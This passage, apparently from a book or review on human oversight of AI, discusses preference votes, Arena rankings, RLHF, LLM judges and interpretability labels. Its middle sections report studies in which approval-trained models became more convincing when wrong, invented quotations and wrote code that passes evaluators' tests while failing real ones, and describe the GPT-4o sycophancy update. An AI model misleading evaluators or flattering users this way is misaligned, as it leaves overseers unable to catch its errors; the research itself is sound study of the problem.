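Bodkin and colleagues report that reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote less than half as many comments per line of code in mid-2026 as in early 2024, which they present as evidence that human attention is already declining. But the number of lines had grown greatly, so comments per line could have fallen even if reviewers spent as much time as before. The share of changes that received a human review stayed at about 80% for code with no detected AI use.

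Nobody has tried a comprehension audit. The auditors could judge answers only against their own understanding of the work, and contributors might explain a design fluently while overlooking a serious mistake in it. A pilot could test for this by including some contributions with known faults and checking whether the teams that failed the audit were the ones that had missed those faults.

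## Preference votes and models trained to win them

In a preference vote, a person only has to say which of two answers is better, whereas an expert reviewer has to decide whether a piece of AI work is acceptable. Nobody has to define a good answer or write an answer key, so votes are easy to collect in large numbers. Developers use these votes to rank and train language models.

The best-known source of votes is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena. As *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes it, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two randomly chosen, anonymous models. The user can vote for one answer, call a tie or call both bad, and the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voting is voluntary, so the results reflect the preferences of people who chose to visit the site and vote.

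### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor one score and predicts every contest from the gap between two scores. If models A and B have scores a and b, then on the scale most leaderboards use

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

If A is 100 points ahead, its predicted chance of winning a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. With a 400-point lead, the chance is 91%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores affect these predictions. The average score (often 1,000) is arbitrary, so it would be the same for ten terrible models as for ten excellent ones.

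If each model has a single score, the results of some matchups determine the results of others. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, A should beat C six times as often as it loses. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because related models write similar answers, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The correction matters more to a developer who uses the scores to judge how much better a new version is than the old one.

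### Style control

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, adjusted for this by adding four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. They estimated a score for each AI model and a weight for each feature at the same time. An AI model that wins mainly against shorter answers gets a lower score than it would without this adjustment, because the weight on length accounts for some of its wins.

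Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The adjustment lowered small models such as GPT-4o-mini and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the features, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

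Style control cannot distinguish length that voters merely like from length that makes an answer better. Suppose the bank's loan officers vote on memos from several language models. One model's memos are long because they compare each applicant's payslips with the income on the form, and another's are long because they repeat the form. The statistical model applies a single weight for length to both, so it lowers the first model's score for including the payslip checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

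Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for evidence that adjusted rankings measure ability better. They used 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. When bold text was the only feature in their statistical model, one standard deviation more of it was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they added other formatting, and to 11% when they also added length and vocabulary. These features usually appear together, so the estimate for any one depends on which others are included.

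The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but it did not bring the ranking closer to independent tests of ability. Across the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation with the index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two correlations could easily be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and say that only an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content fixed could show which ranking is right.

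### Lawyers and longer answers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such an experiment. Its participants were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the other 40 came through a data company. The tasks were 30 realistic pieces of legal work, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, with instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and analytical depth.

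When the lawyers compared two documents, they preferred the one from the higher quality level 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents separately against detailed criteria written by legal experts, the higher-level document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, and each evaluation took more than twice as long. However, the higher-level document was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so the lawyers could have reached 66.9% by favoring longer documents, without judging quality at all.

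The researchers therefore reversed the difference in length. For example, if an excellent document had 1,500 words and its rival had 1,000, they had Claude rewrite the rival to about 2,000 words. Twelve of the lawyers then made 300 judgements on pairs they had seen before, with the weaker document now longer. Their preference for the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

The figure would have stayed at 70.3% if length had made no difference, and fallen to 29.7% (100 minus 70.3) if only length had mattered. Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the rewriting changed nothing else. Under these assumptions, half the fall, or 13.3 percentage points, is the effect of length. That is about two thirds of the excellent documents' original 20.3-point advantage over an even split. With only twelve lawyers, this is a rough estimate,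 and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 44% to 94%.

The assumption that only length changed is doubtful. A model told to write twice as many words may add useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer the new version. The follow-up also had no comparison group in which Claude rewrote the weaker document at its original length, so some of the fall could come from the rewriting itself. The result still shows that experienced professionals can change their votes when a weaker document gets longer, but not how often they were wrong to do so.

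### A small arena with a wide spread

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used votes to compare ten assistants trained by AI agents. Each agent had six days to turn the same base model into a chatbot. Visitors to a research conference and to a website then compared the results, with NVIDIA's own chatbot version of the base model as a reference. The voters seem to have paid attention, since they passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic.

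The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These figures do not isolate the effect of length, because the better-rated assistants also tended to write longer answers.

Without style control, the ten assistants' ratings spanned 365 points, so the best would be expected to beat the worst 89% of the time. With style control, the ratings spanned 208 points, which gives an expected win rate of 77% when the answers have the same style. The adjustment also removed NVIDIA's 21-point lead over the best of the ten.

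The assistant in last place gained 91 points from style control. A fifth of its answers were shorter than 150 characters, or about 25 words, and many voters may have rejected them because they left out information the voters needed. If so, the adjustment treated a real fault as a matter of style.

These ratings rest on 795 votes and eleven models, so the style weights are imprecise. The 95% interval for the weight on length runs from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes zero. The narrower spread is what one would expect if presentation influenced votes, but this arena's data are not enough to determine how much of the original 365-point spread was due to presentation.

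### Selection for missed errors

When developers train a model to win approval, people's judgements affect its answers, which was not true in the cases discussed so far. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgements, and then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

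Suppose the bank's model writes 100 recommendations on difficult applications. Twenty are right, 60 contain a mistake that a loan officer would notice, and 20 contain one that the officer would miss. The officer approves 40, which are the 20 correct recommendations and the 20 with unnoticed mistakes. The bank then trains the model until it produces only these two kinds of recommendation, in equal numbers.

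| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, and the officer notices | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong, and the officer misses it | 20 | 50 |
| Approved | 40 | 100 |
| Share of wrong recommendations that the officer catches | 75% | 0% |

Training improved the model's accuracy from 20% to 50%. But approval has risen to 100%, and the officer can no longer find any of the errors. The officer is as skilled as before, but training removed the visible errors, leaving only those the officer could not see, without anyone intending to deceive. If the model had been unable to produce right answers, the same training would have raised approval from 25% (20 of the 80 wrong recommendations) to 100% and left every recommendation wrong.

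A reward model adds errors of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did, but favoured answers that agree with the user about as much. People who check the trained model may therefore notice the excess jargon, but they are less likely to object when it agrees with users too readily, because they share the preference that produced this behaviour.

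Developers can also select for votes without training. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Singh and colleagues found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Arena and published only the best result. If ten variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

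### Evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. They used small models (about seven billion parameters, now several generations old) on two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

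Thirty-five people with experience of close reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers to the reading questions. They had the passage and three minutes for each question. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

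One version of the reading model's reward imitated people's judgements of arguments for this kind of question, and the other imitated Arena votes. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

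| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, if at all. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the errors were on the same problems. With the task-specific reward, people judging the reading answers did worse than guessing.

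Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the change. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing quotations and statistics than the untrained model did.

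### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the software had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model never received the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. When they repeated the training, the model learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

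They then repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and showed the full passages to both the language model and the reward model. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so the missing text explains much of the difference.

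The model did not have access to the passage, which weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It was in much the same position as a bank model that cannot produce right answers and can gain approval only by persuasion. If it had been given the passage, it could have gained approval by answering correctly.

But the critique does not show that errors stay as easy to catch when training works properly. In the bank example, accuracy and the share of missed errors rose together. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation with their corrected model, so they could not tell whether the same happened here. They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment measured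 how strong that incentive is in practice.

### Approval and newer models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training had included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well on the company's standard tests and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

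The trial was not an independent check, because it relied on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. OpenAI had changed several things at once and says only that user feedback probably contributed, so the case does not measure the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

In the second stage of *RSI Arena*, which used models from 2026, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days to improve it. In a new round of voting, eight of the ten assistants narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's model, with a median gain of 28 points after style control. Their scores on tests of ability hardly changed, and larger gains in the votes did not reliably come with larger gains on the tests.

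The assistant that gained most, 172 points, increased its median answer from 61 tokens to 508. The longer answers may have been a real improvement, since the earlier ones were so short. The agents had also found other ways to please voters, although one concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another assistant gained 98 points with answers of about the same length as before.

One assistant became less safe as it gained votes, and another became safer. A developer who saw only the votes would have counted both as successes. The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 points in the votes, but its score for giving useful help with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 24.5, on a scale where lower is safer. The same score fell from 12.2 to 1.2 for the assistant with the largest gain in votes.

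No agents got the extra three days without the votes, so the experiment cannot show how much of any change came from the feedback. It also did not measure whether voters became worse at noticing errors, the central question in Wen and colleagues' study.

### What a vote can support

Votes are good evidence of what people prefer if the voters, the questions and the time spent resemble the situation of interest. To learn which of two chatbots its customers prefer, the bank can let them try both with their own questions and count the votes. These conditions can matter a good deal. On Compar:IA, the link between bold text and winning was much weaker in multi-turn conversations than in single exchanges, although the people who kept talking may have differed in other ways.

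Users' votes also partly agree with expert judgment. In *Search Arena* (2025), which covers models that search the web, experts agreed with users' choices 68% of the time when neither called a tie, compared with 50% by chance. But the researchers treat the winning answer as the one the user preferred, not the correct one.

Most voters cannot tell which answer is correct, and many do not check. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 rated conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Two users had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another dismissed accurate replies about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) tested deliberately flawed answers and found that raters scored those with factual errors above those that were too short or ungrammatical.

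Safety is even harder to judge from votes, because a person who asks for a recipe doesn't see how the model responds to requests for help with fraud. The bank would have to test the chatbot with such requests, and check what the chatbot tells customers about their loans against the actual terms.

A useful check on a model trained on people's approval has to draw on something those people lacked, such as more time, the source documents or an answer key. Wen and colleagues could count the errors their evaluators missed only because other people, working without a time limit, had already established the right answers.

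## Human labels as the standard for features and automated judges

Researchers rarely know in advance what the numbers inside a language model represent, so they use human judgement as the standard. People can check only a small sample, so researchers then look for an LLM judge (a language model used in place of human raters) whose ratings match theirs, and use it to check the rest.

### How a feature gets its label

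A language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. These items are its features. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, describe the two steps as

f = φ(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

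The first step turns the model's list x into a much longer list f, in which the function φ leaves most entries at zero. The second step uses f to compute x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts the W and b values so that x̂ is close to x while few entries of f are nonzero. Jin and colleagues' dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, had 65,536 features, of which about 60 to 120 were active at a time.

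This training produces features without names. To name a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is most active, mark the words that activated it, and ask a person or a language model what those words have in common. For one feature, the marked words included a "round" bowl, a "circular" cross section and the "circular" craters of the Moon, and a language model labelled it as responding to words for round or circular shapes. A second model then used the label to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. One passage mentioned the "eleventh round" of a competition, which uses a word from the label in a different sense. The share of correct predictions is the feature's interpretability score.

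A high score shows that the label predicts well where the feature is active in passages like those tested, but the label may still have exceptions that nobody has seen. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" because a more specific feature activates instead. Someone checking a handful of passages would probably miss this exception.

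### The intruder test

A low score for a feature's label can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or just that the label is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by not using labels. In its intruder test, a person sees five short passages, four that activate the feature and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers know the correct answer because they can compute which passages activate the feature.

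The idea comes from research on topic models, programs that sort a collection of documents into themes and represent each theme as a list of words. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a theme, added a word from another theme, and asked people to find the intruder. Most people readily pick "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. But when a theme's own five words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people chose "taxis" instead of the real intruder. The researchers compared three kinds of topic model and found that the kind that usually did best on the standard measure of quality, predicting unseen documents, had the least coherent themes.

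Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 56 features from a very small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% on passages where the feature was most active. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on about one in seven.

People can therefore often see what a feature's passages have in common without being told. The scores don't show how precisely they identified the pattern, because the intruder was a randomly chosen passage that activated other features. If a feature responds only to circles, someone who thinks it responds to geometry in general would still spot an intruder about tax law.

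People may also have identified some intruders from the markings alone. The researchers marked the words that activated the feature in four passages and random words in the intruder. Random words will often be "the" or "of", so a person could sometimes find the intruder by looking for the least meaningful markings. A useful control would combine an intruder with four passages from four different features. If people still scored above the 20% expected from guessing, they would be using the markings.

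### From people to judges

Nobody can take the intruder test for 65,536 features, so Paulo and Belrose also gave it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the 56 features, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Claude scored lower than the people on most features, so its scores are better for ranking features than for estimating how many people would understand. On a separate set of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The correlations for this set are rough because each feature had only three to five tests.

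The correlation supports using Claude for this test on features like these. But the later history of topic models shows that an automated substitute for human judgement can mislead when researchers use it on new kinds of models without checking it again. Chang and colleagues had suggested building such a substitute. According to *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022), researchers adopted an automated coherence score in 2014 because it agreed with people's preferences, and kept using it for a new generation of topic models based on neural networks. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) compared the score with human tests on the newer models and found that it ranked some models above others when people found no meaningful difference between them.

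Recent validations of LLM judges are often small. Jin and colleagues had three people describe 30 features and predict which passages would activate them, 450 predictions each. On average, their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. But when the researchers used the predictions to score each feature, the correlations between the model's scores and the three people's were only 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86. Both results can hold because each score came from 15 predictions, so one different answer moves it by almost seven points, and the features' scores were mostly high and close together. The judge is therefore a good substitute for people's individual predictions, but less reliable for deciding which of two good features is clearer.

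Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, checked a judge that scores accounts of how a feature's inputs relate to its effects on the model's output. Two researchers rated 40 such accounts without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's pass or fail decisions matched one researcher's on 38 accounts and the other's on 37, and the researchers matched each other on 37. The team had chosen features with low, middle and high scores, which probably made agreement easier than on borderline cases. The researchers rated how plausible the accounts were, so agreement with their ratings cannot establish that the accounts are faithful.

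### Agreement beyond chance

Percentages like these are hard to interpret unless you know how often each answer occurs. Suppose the bank uses an LLM judge to check its loan recommendations, and a loan officer labels 100 of them for comparison.

| | Officer passes | Officer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 |

The two agree on 90%, but because each passes 90 recommendations, chance alone would produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore only 0.44. It is low because the judge failed only five of the ten recommendations that the officer failed, as the table shows.

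If the officer and the judge had each failed half the recommendations, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa becomes erratic when nearly all the labels are the same, a problem that *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) calls the kappa paradox. If the officer and the judge pass the same 98 of 100 recommendations and each fails one that the other passes, they agree 98% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero. Publishing the four counts avoids the problem, because readers can see how many failures the comparison included.

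Jin and colleagues report no kappa, but chance is unlikely to explain their 97.3% agreement. In the example they print, about a third of the test passages fit the label. At that rate, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa about 0.94.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percentage agreement with kappa for 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, judges that agreed with the experts about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason for the gap, can't fully explain it, since 85% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. Much of the gap probably comes from the judges' trouble with ties, because the percentages left out pairs that the experts had called a tie, while kappa apparently included them.

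The same study shows that a consistent judge can still be biased. Two of the models gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated a comparison, but they also favoured answers in one position. One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both positions.

### How human disagreement limits agreement

Even a perfect automated judge will disagree with people when they make mistakes. If each loan officer mislabels a random 20% of recommendations, a judge that is always right will agree with any one officer 80% of the time, but two officers will agree 68% of the time (0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20). A judge can therefore agree with people more often than people agree with one another.

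Comparing a judge with the average of several people's ratings widens this gap, because averaging cancels some of the raters' individual errors. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its judge agreed more closely with the average of three ratings than the raters agreed with each other.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculates the limit for numerical ratings, using a dataset of 1,600 summaries of news articles. Let R₁ be the correlation between two raters of the same kind. If their errors are independent, the reliability of an average of k raters is

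R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁),

and the highest correlation that a judge can be expected to reach with that average is the square root of R_k. When experts rated how relevant the summaries were, R₁ was 0.453. For three experts, R_k is 1.359 / 1.906, or 0.713, and the limit is about 0.84. For a single expert, it would be 0.67.

A judge's agreement with a person is easier to interpret when compared with the agreement between two people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge classified how far a chatbot had revised a claim after a user disagreed with it. The judge's kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. The original distinctions were evidently hard to draw, because the judge's kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers merged the categories for keeping and modifying a claim, and those for abandoning and replacing one. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026),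 which concerns harmful behaviour by AI systems, the figures were 0.71 for the judge and 0.76 for pairs of people.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on how researchers combine several people's answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found that judges agreed with medical experts 83% of the time in the median study. But one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority of the experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easier when the experts disagree, because more answers count as agreement.

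### Two panels, two verdicts

Correcting for random error helps only if the raters are judging the right thing. In Narayanan's study, a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had already rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan compared each panel's average ratings with the scores given by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

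| | Correlation with the expert panel | Correlation with the crowd panel |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| The other panel | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| One member, compared with the rest of the same panel | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The ranges cover the four qualities. The same judge looks fairly good or useless depending on which panel it is compared with. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the difference. Larger versions of the judge agreed more with the experts (the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55), but no more with the crowd.

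The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they were not answering at random. The news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in their ratings, while the program that wrote the summary accounted for about 1%, no more than expected by chance. In the experts' ratings, the program accounted for 18% to 34%. The crowd's ratings were therefore useless for comparing summarizing programs, although they would score as highly reliable by the usual calculation.

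Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right or identify why the panels differed. The experts rated the summaries twice and saw one another's scores before the second round, which probably made them agree more. Narayanan's claim that the judge reproduces the experts' standard faithfully is too strong. On relevance, the judge agreed with the experts as closely as a single expert agreed with the rest of the panel, but its agreement was well below that level on the other three qualities.

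### Disagreement about values

Averaging labels assumes that raters are trying to measure the same thing and sometimes get it wrong. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons why people disagree about whether an AI system's output is safe. Some have misunderstood the task, which better instructions can fix. Some interpret an unclear rule differently, which a clearer rule can fix. Others care about different harms, and neither change would remove that disagreement. Hiring more raters would only show more precisely how people are divided.

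*DisaBench* (2026), which tests language models for harms to disabled people, shows how much a measured harm rate can depend on how researchers settle disagreements between raters. Its raters disagreed about whether 143 of 525 responses were harmful, and their average kappa was only 0.31. When rating the prompts, each rater gave the highest scores to the kinds of harm closest to their own experience of disability. A fifth person decided the disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful, for an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate could have ranged from about 13%, if that person had called all the disputed responses safe, to 40%, if they had called them all harmful.

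Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, interviewed three psychiatrists about their ratings of 360 AI responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, and least about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. Suppose the first gives 5 to a response that immediately refers the user to a crisis line, and the second gives it 1 because the user may stop talking. A judge trained to predict their average of 3 would learn a standard that neither of them holds.

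The interviews make this interpretation plausible, but they cannot establish that the psychiatrists' philosophies caused the ratings, because people can give coherent reasons for scores they reached in some other way. Some of the gaps, which were as large as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, may also reflect that some psychiatrists scored more strictly than others, as with the reviewers of the AI job interviewer. Researchers could adjust for strictness and check whether the psychiatrists still ranked the responses differently.

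### Errors that people and judges share

When people share a mistake, a judge that repeats it agrees with them more often than a judge that avoids it. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 recommendations rest on a misread income in a foreign currency, and none of the bank's officers notices. They pass all 10 and label the other 90 correctly. A judge that is always right then agrees with the officers 90% of the time, while one that copies them agrees 100% of the time, so a bank that chooses the judge with the higher agreement will pick the worse one.

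*AltRA-Test* (2026) describes this as a limitation of every test that uses human labels as its reference. In one of its simulations, the human labelers had a bias that the judge lacked. A better judge then agreed with them less and passed the validation tests less often, about 90% of the time.

To find shared errors, researchers need some cases whose answers don't depend on the raters' opinions, such as planted faults or mathematics problems. Norman and colleagues included one such test, JudgeBench, whose labels record which of two answers is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, but only the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench. The judges' kappas all fell between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench but ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so judges that agreed with people's preferences to a similar degree differed widely in their ability to recognize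 a correct answer. The two tests also cover different subjects, which may partly explain the change in ranking.

### A clear label and a feature's effects

Even a correct label that people and judges agree on describes only the text that activates a feature, and the feature may affect the model's output in a different way. Liu and colleagues studied both activation and effect in Gemma-2-2B, amplifying features and recording which words became more likely. A feature that responds to tourism promoted related words such as "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", but a feature that responds to the word "progress" promoted British English forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". People could easily pass an intruder test on the second feature and agree on its label without suspecting this effect.

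Of 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both what they respond to and what they promote, 29% had two descriptions with the same meaning, 64% had descriptions that were different but related, and 7% had descriptions with no established connection. These proportions depend on fine distinctions. Liu and colleagues count a feature that responds to legal citations and promotes "amended" and "statutes" as having two different meanings, but one that responds to building materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as having one. Two researchers who sorted 40 features into the three groups agreed on 70% of them, with a kappa of 0.58.

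If the bank's engineers find a feature that everyone labels "missed payments", they may suppress it to see whether the model still refuses applicants. If the feature mainly promotes formal legal wording, the model will keep refusing them in plainer English, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that missed payments don't affect its decisions.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether autoencoders with clearer features are also more useful for steering, which means amplifying a feature to make the model write about a chosen concept. The researchers trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. An LLM judge scored interpretability by predicting when each autoencoder's features would be active. Another judge rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

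They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the autoencoder with the clearer features was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. Interpretability is therefore a weak guide to usefulness. The comparison used averages for whole autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether the clearer of two features in the same autoencoder steers better.

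Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions for the next word. This at least doubled the average steering scores, but the gain is probably exaggerated because they tried several groups of features and kept the one that steered best. They report that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanished among the selected features, with a tau of −0.07. But this tau compares interpretability with the percentage improvement in steering, not with how well the selected features steered. An autoencoder that steered badly at first could improve by a large percentage and still steer worse than the others, so the result does not show that clear labels stop mattering once researchers have chosen the most effective features.

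## Why many results allow several readings

An ambiguous result can mislead researchers about people as well as about models. For instance, the experiments with questions about films showed that bad advice made people less accurate, but not that they were foolish to follow it. A bank that saw the same pattern among its loan officers would need to know whether they were foolish to follow the advice before deciding whether to improve the model or the officers' training.

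### When a decision counts as a mistake

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they gave those people enough information to work out the best decision. They use decision theory to define the necessary elements, and illustrate them with a hypothetical study in which people book flights with help from an AI.

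| Element | Meaning | In the flight study |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain state (θ) | A fact the participant doesn't know when deciding | Whether the flight will be delayed |
| Signal (v) | Information about that fact | The route, the airline, recent delays and the AI's prediction |
| Prior | The probability of each state before the signal | How often flights in the study are delayed |
| Action (a) | What the participant can choose | To book or not to book |
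| Scoring rule | The score for each action in each state | Points for each combination of choice and outcome |
| Best response | The action with the highest expected score, given the signal | To book if a delay is unlikely enough |

Participants also need to know how signals and states go together, such as how often flights are late when the AI predicts a delay. They can then use Bayes' rule to find the probability of a state after seeing the signal:

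q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′),

where π(v, θ) is the probability that signal v and state θ occur together, and the sum covers all the possible states.

Hullman and colleagues give these scores for the flight study:

| | On time | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If q is the probability of a delay, booking has an expected score of 0.5(1 − q) − q = 0.5 − 1.5q, and not booking has an expected score of −0.5(1 − q) + 0.8q = −0.5 + 1.3q. The two are equal when q = 1/2.8, so booking has the higher expected score only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%.

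Suppose a participant sees 100 flights that each have a 40% chance of delay. The AI predicts that every flight will be on time, because that is more likely. Someone who understands the scores will decline them all, expecting to gain 2 points (40 × 0.8 − 60 × 0.5) rather than lose 10 by booking them all (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 1). But a researcher who counts a decision as correct when it matches what happened will rate this person about 40% accurate, and someone who books every flight about 60%. The researcher will also conclude that the person who declined under-relied on the AI, because they rejected about 60 correct predictions.

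### Participants who lack the facts

In another version of the flight study, 500 participants each decide on 20 flights and lose 50 cents for every wrong decision. They know the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. Participants who see explanations follow the AI's wrong predictions more often than participants who see none, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

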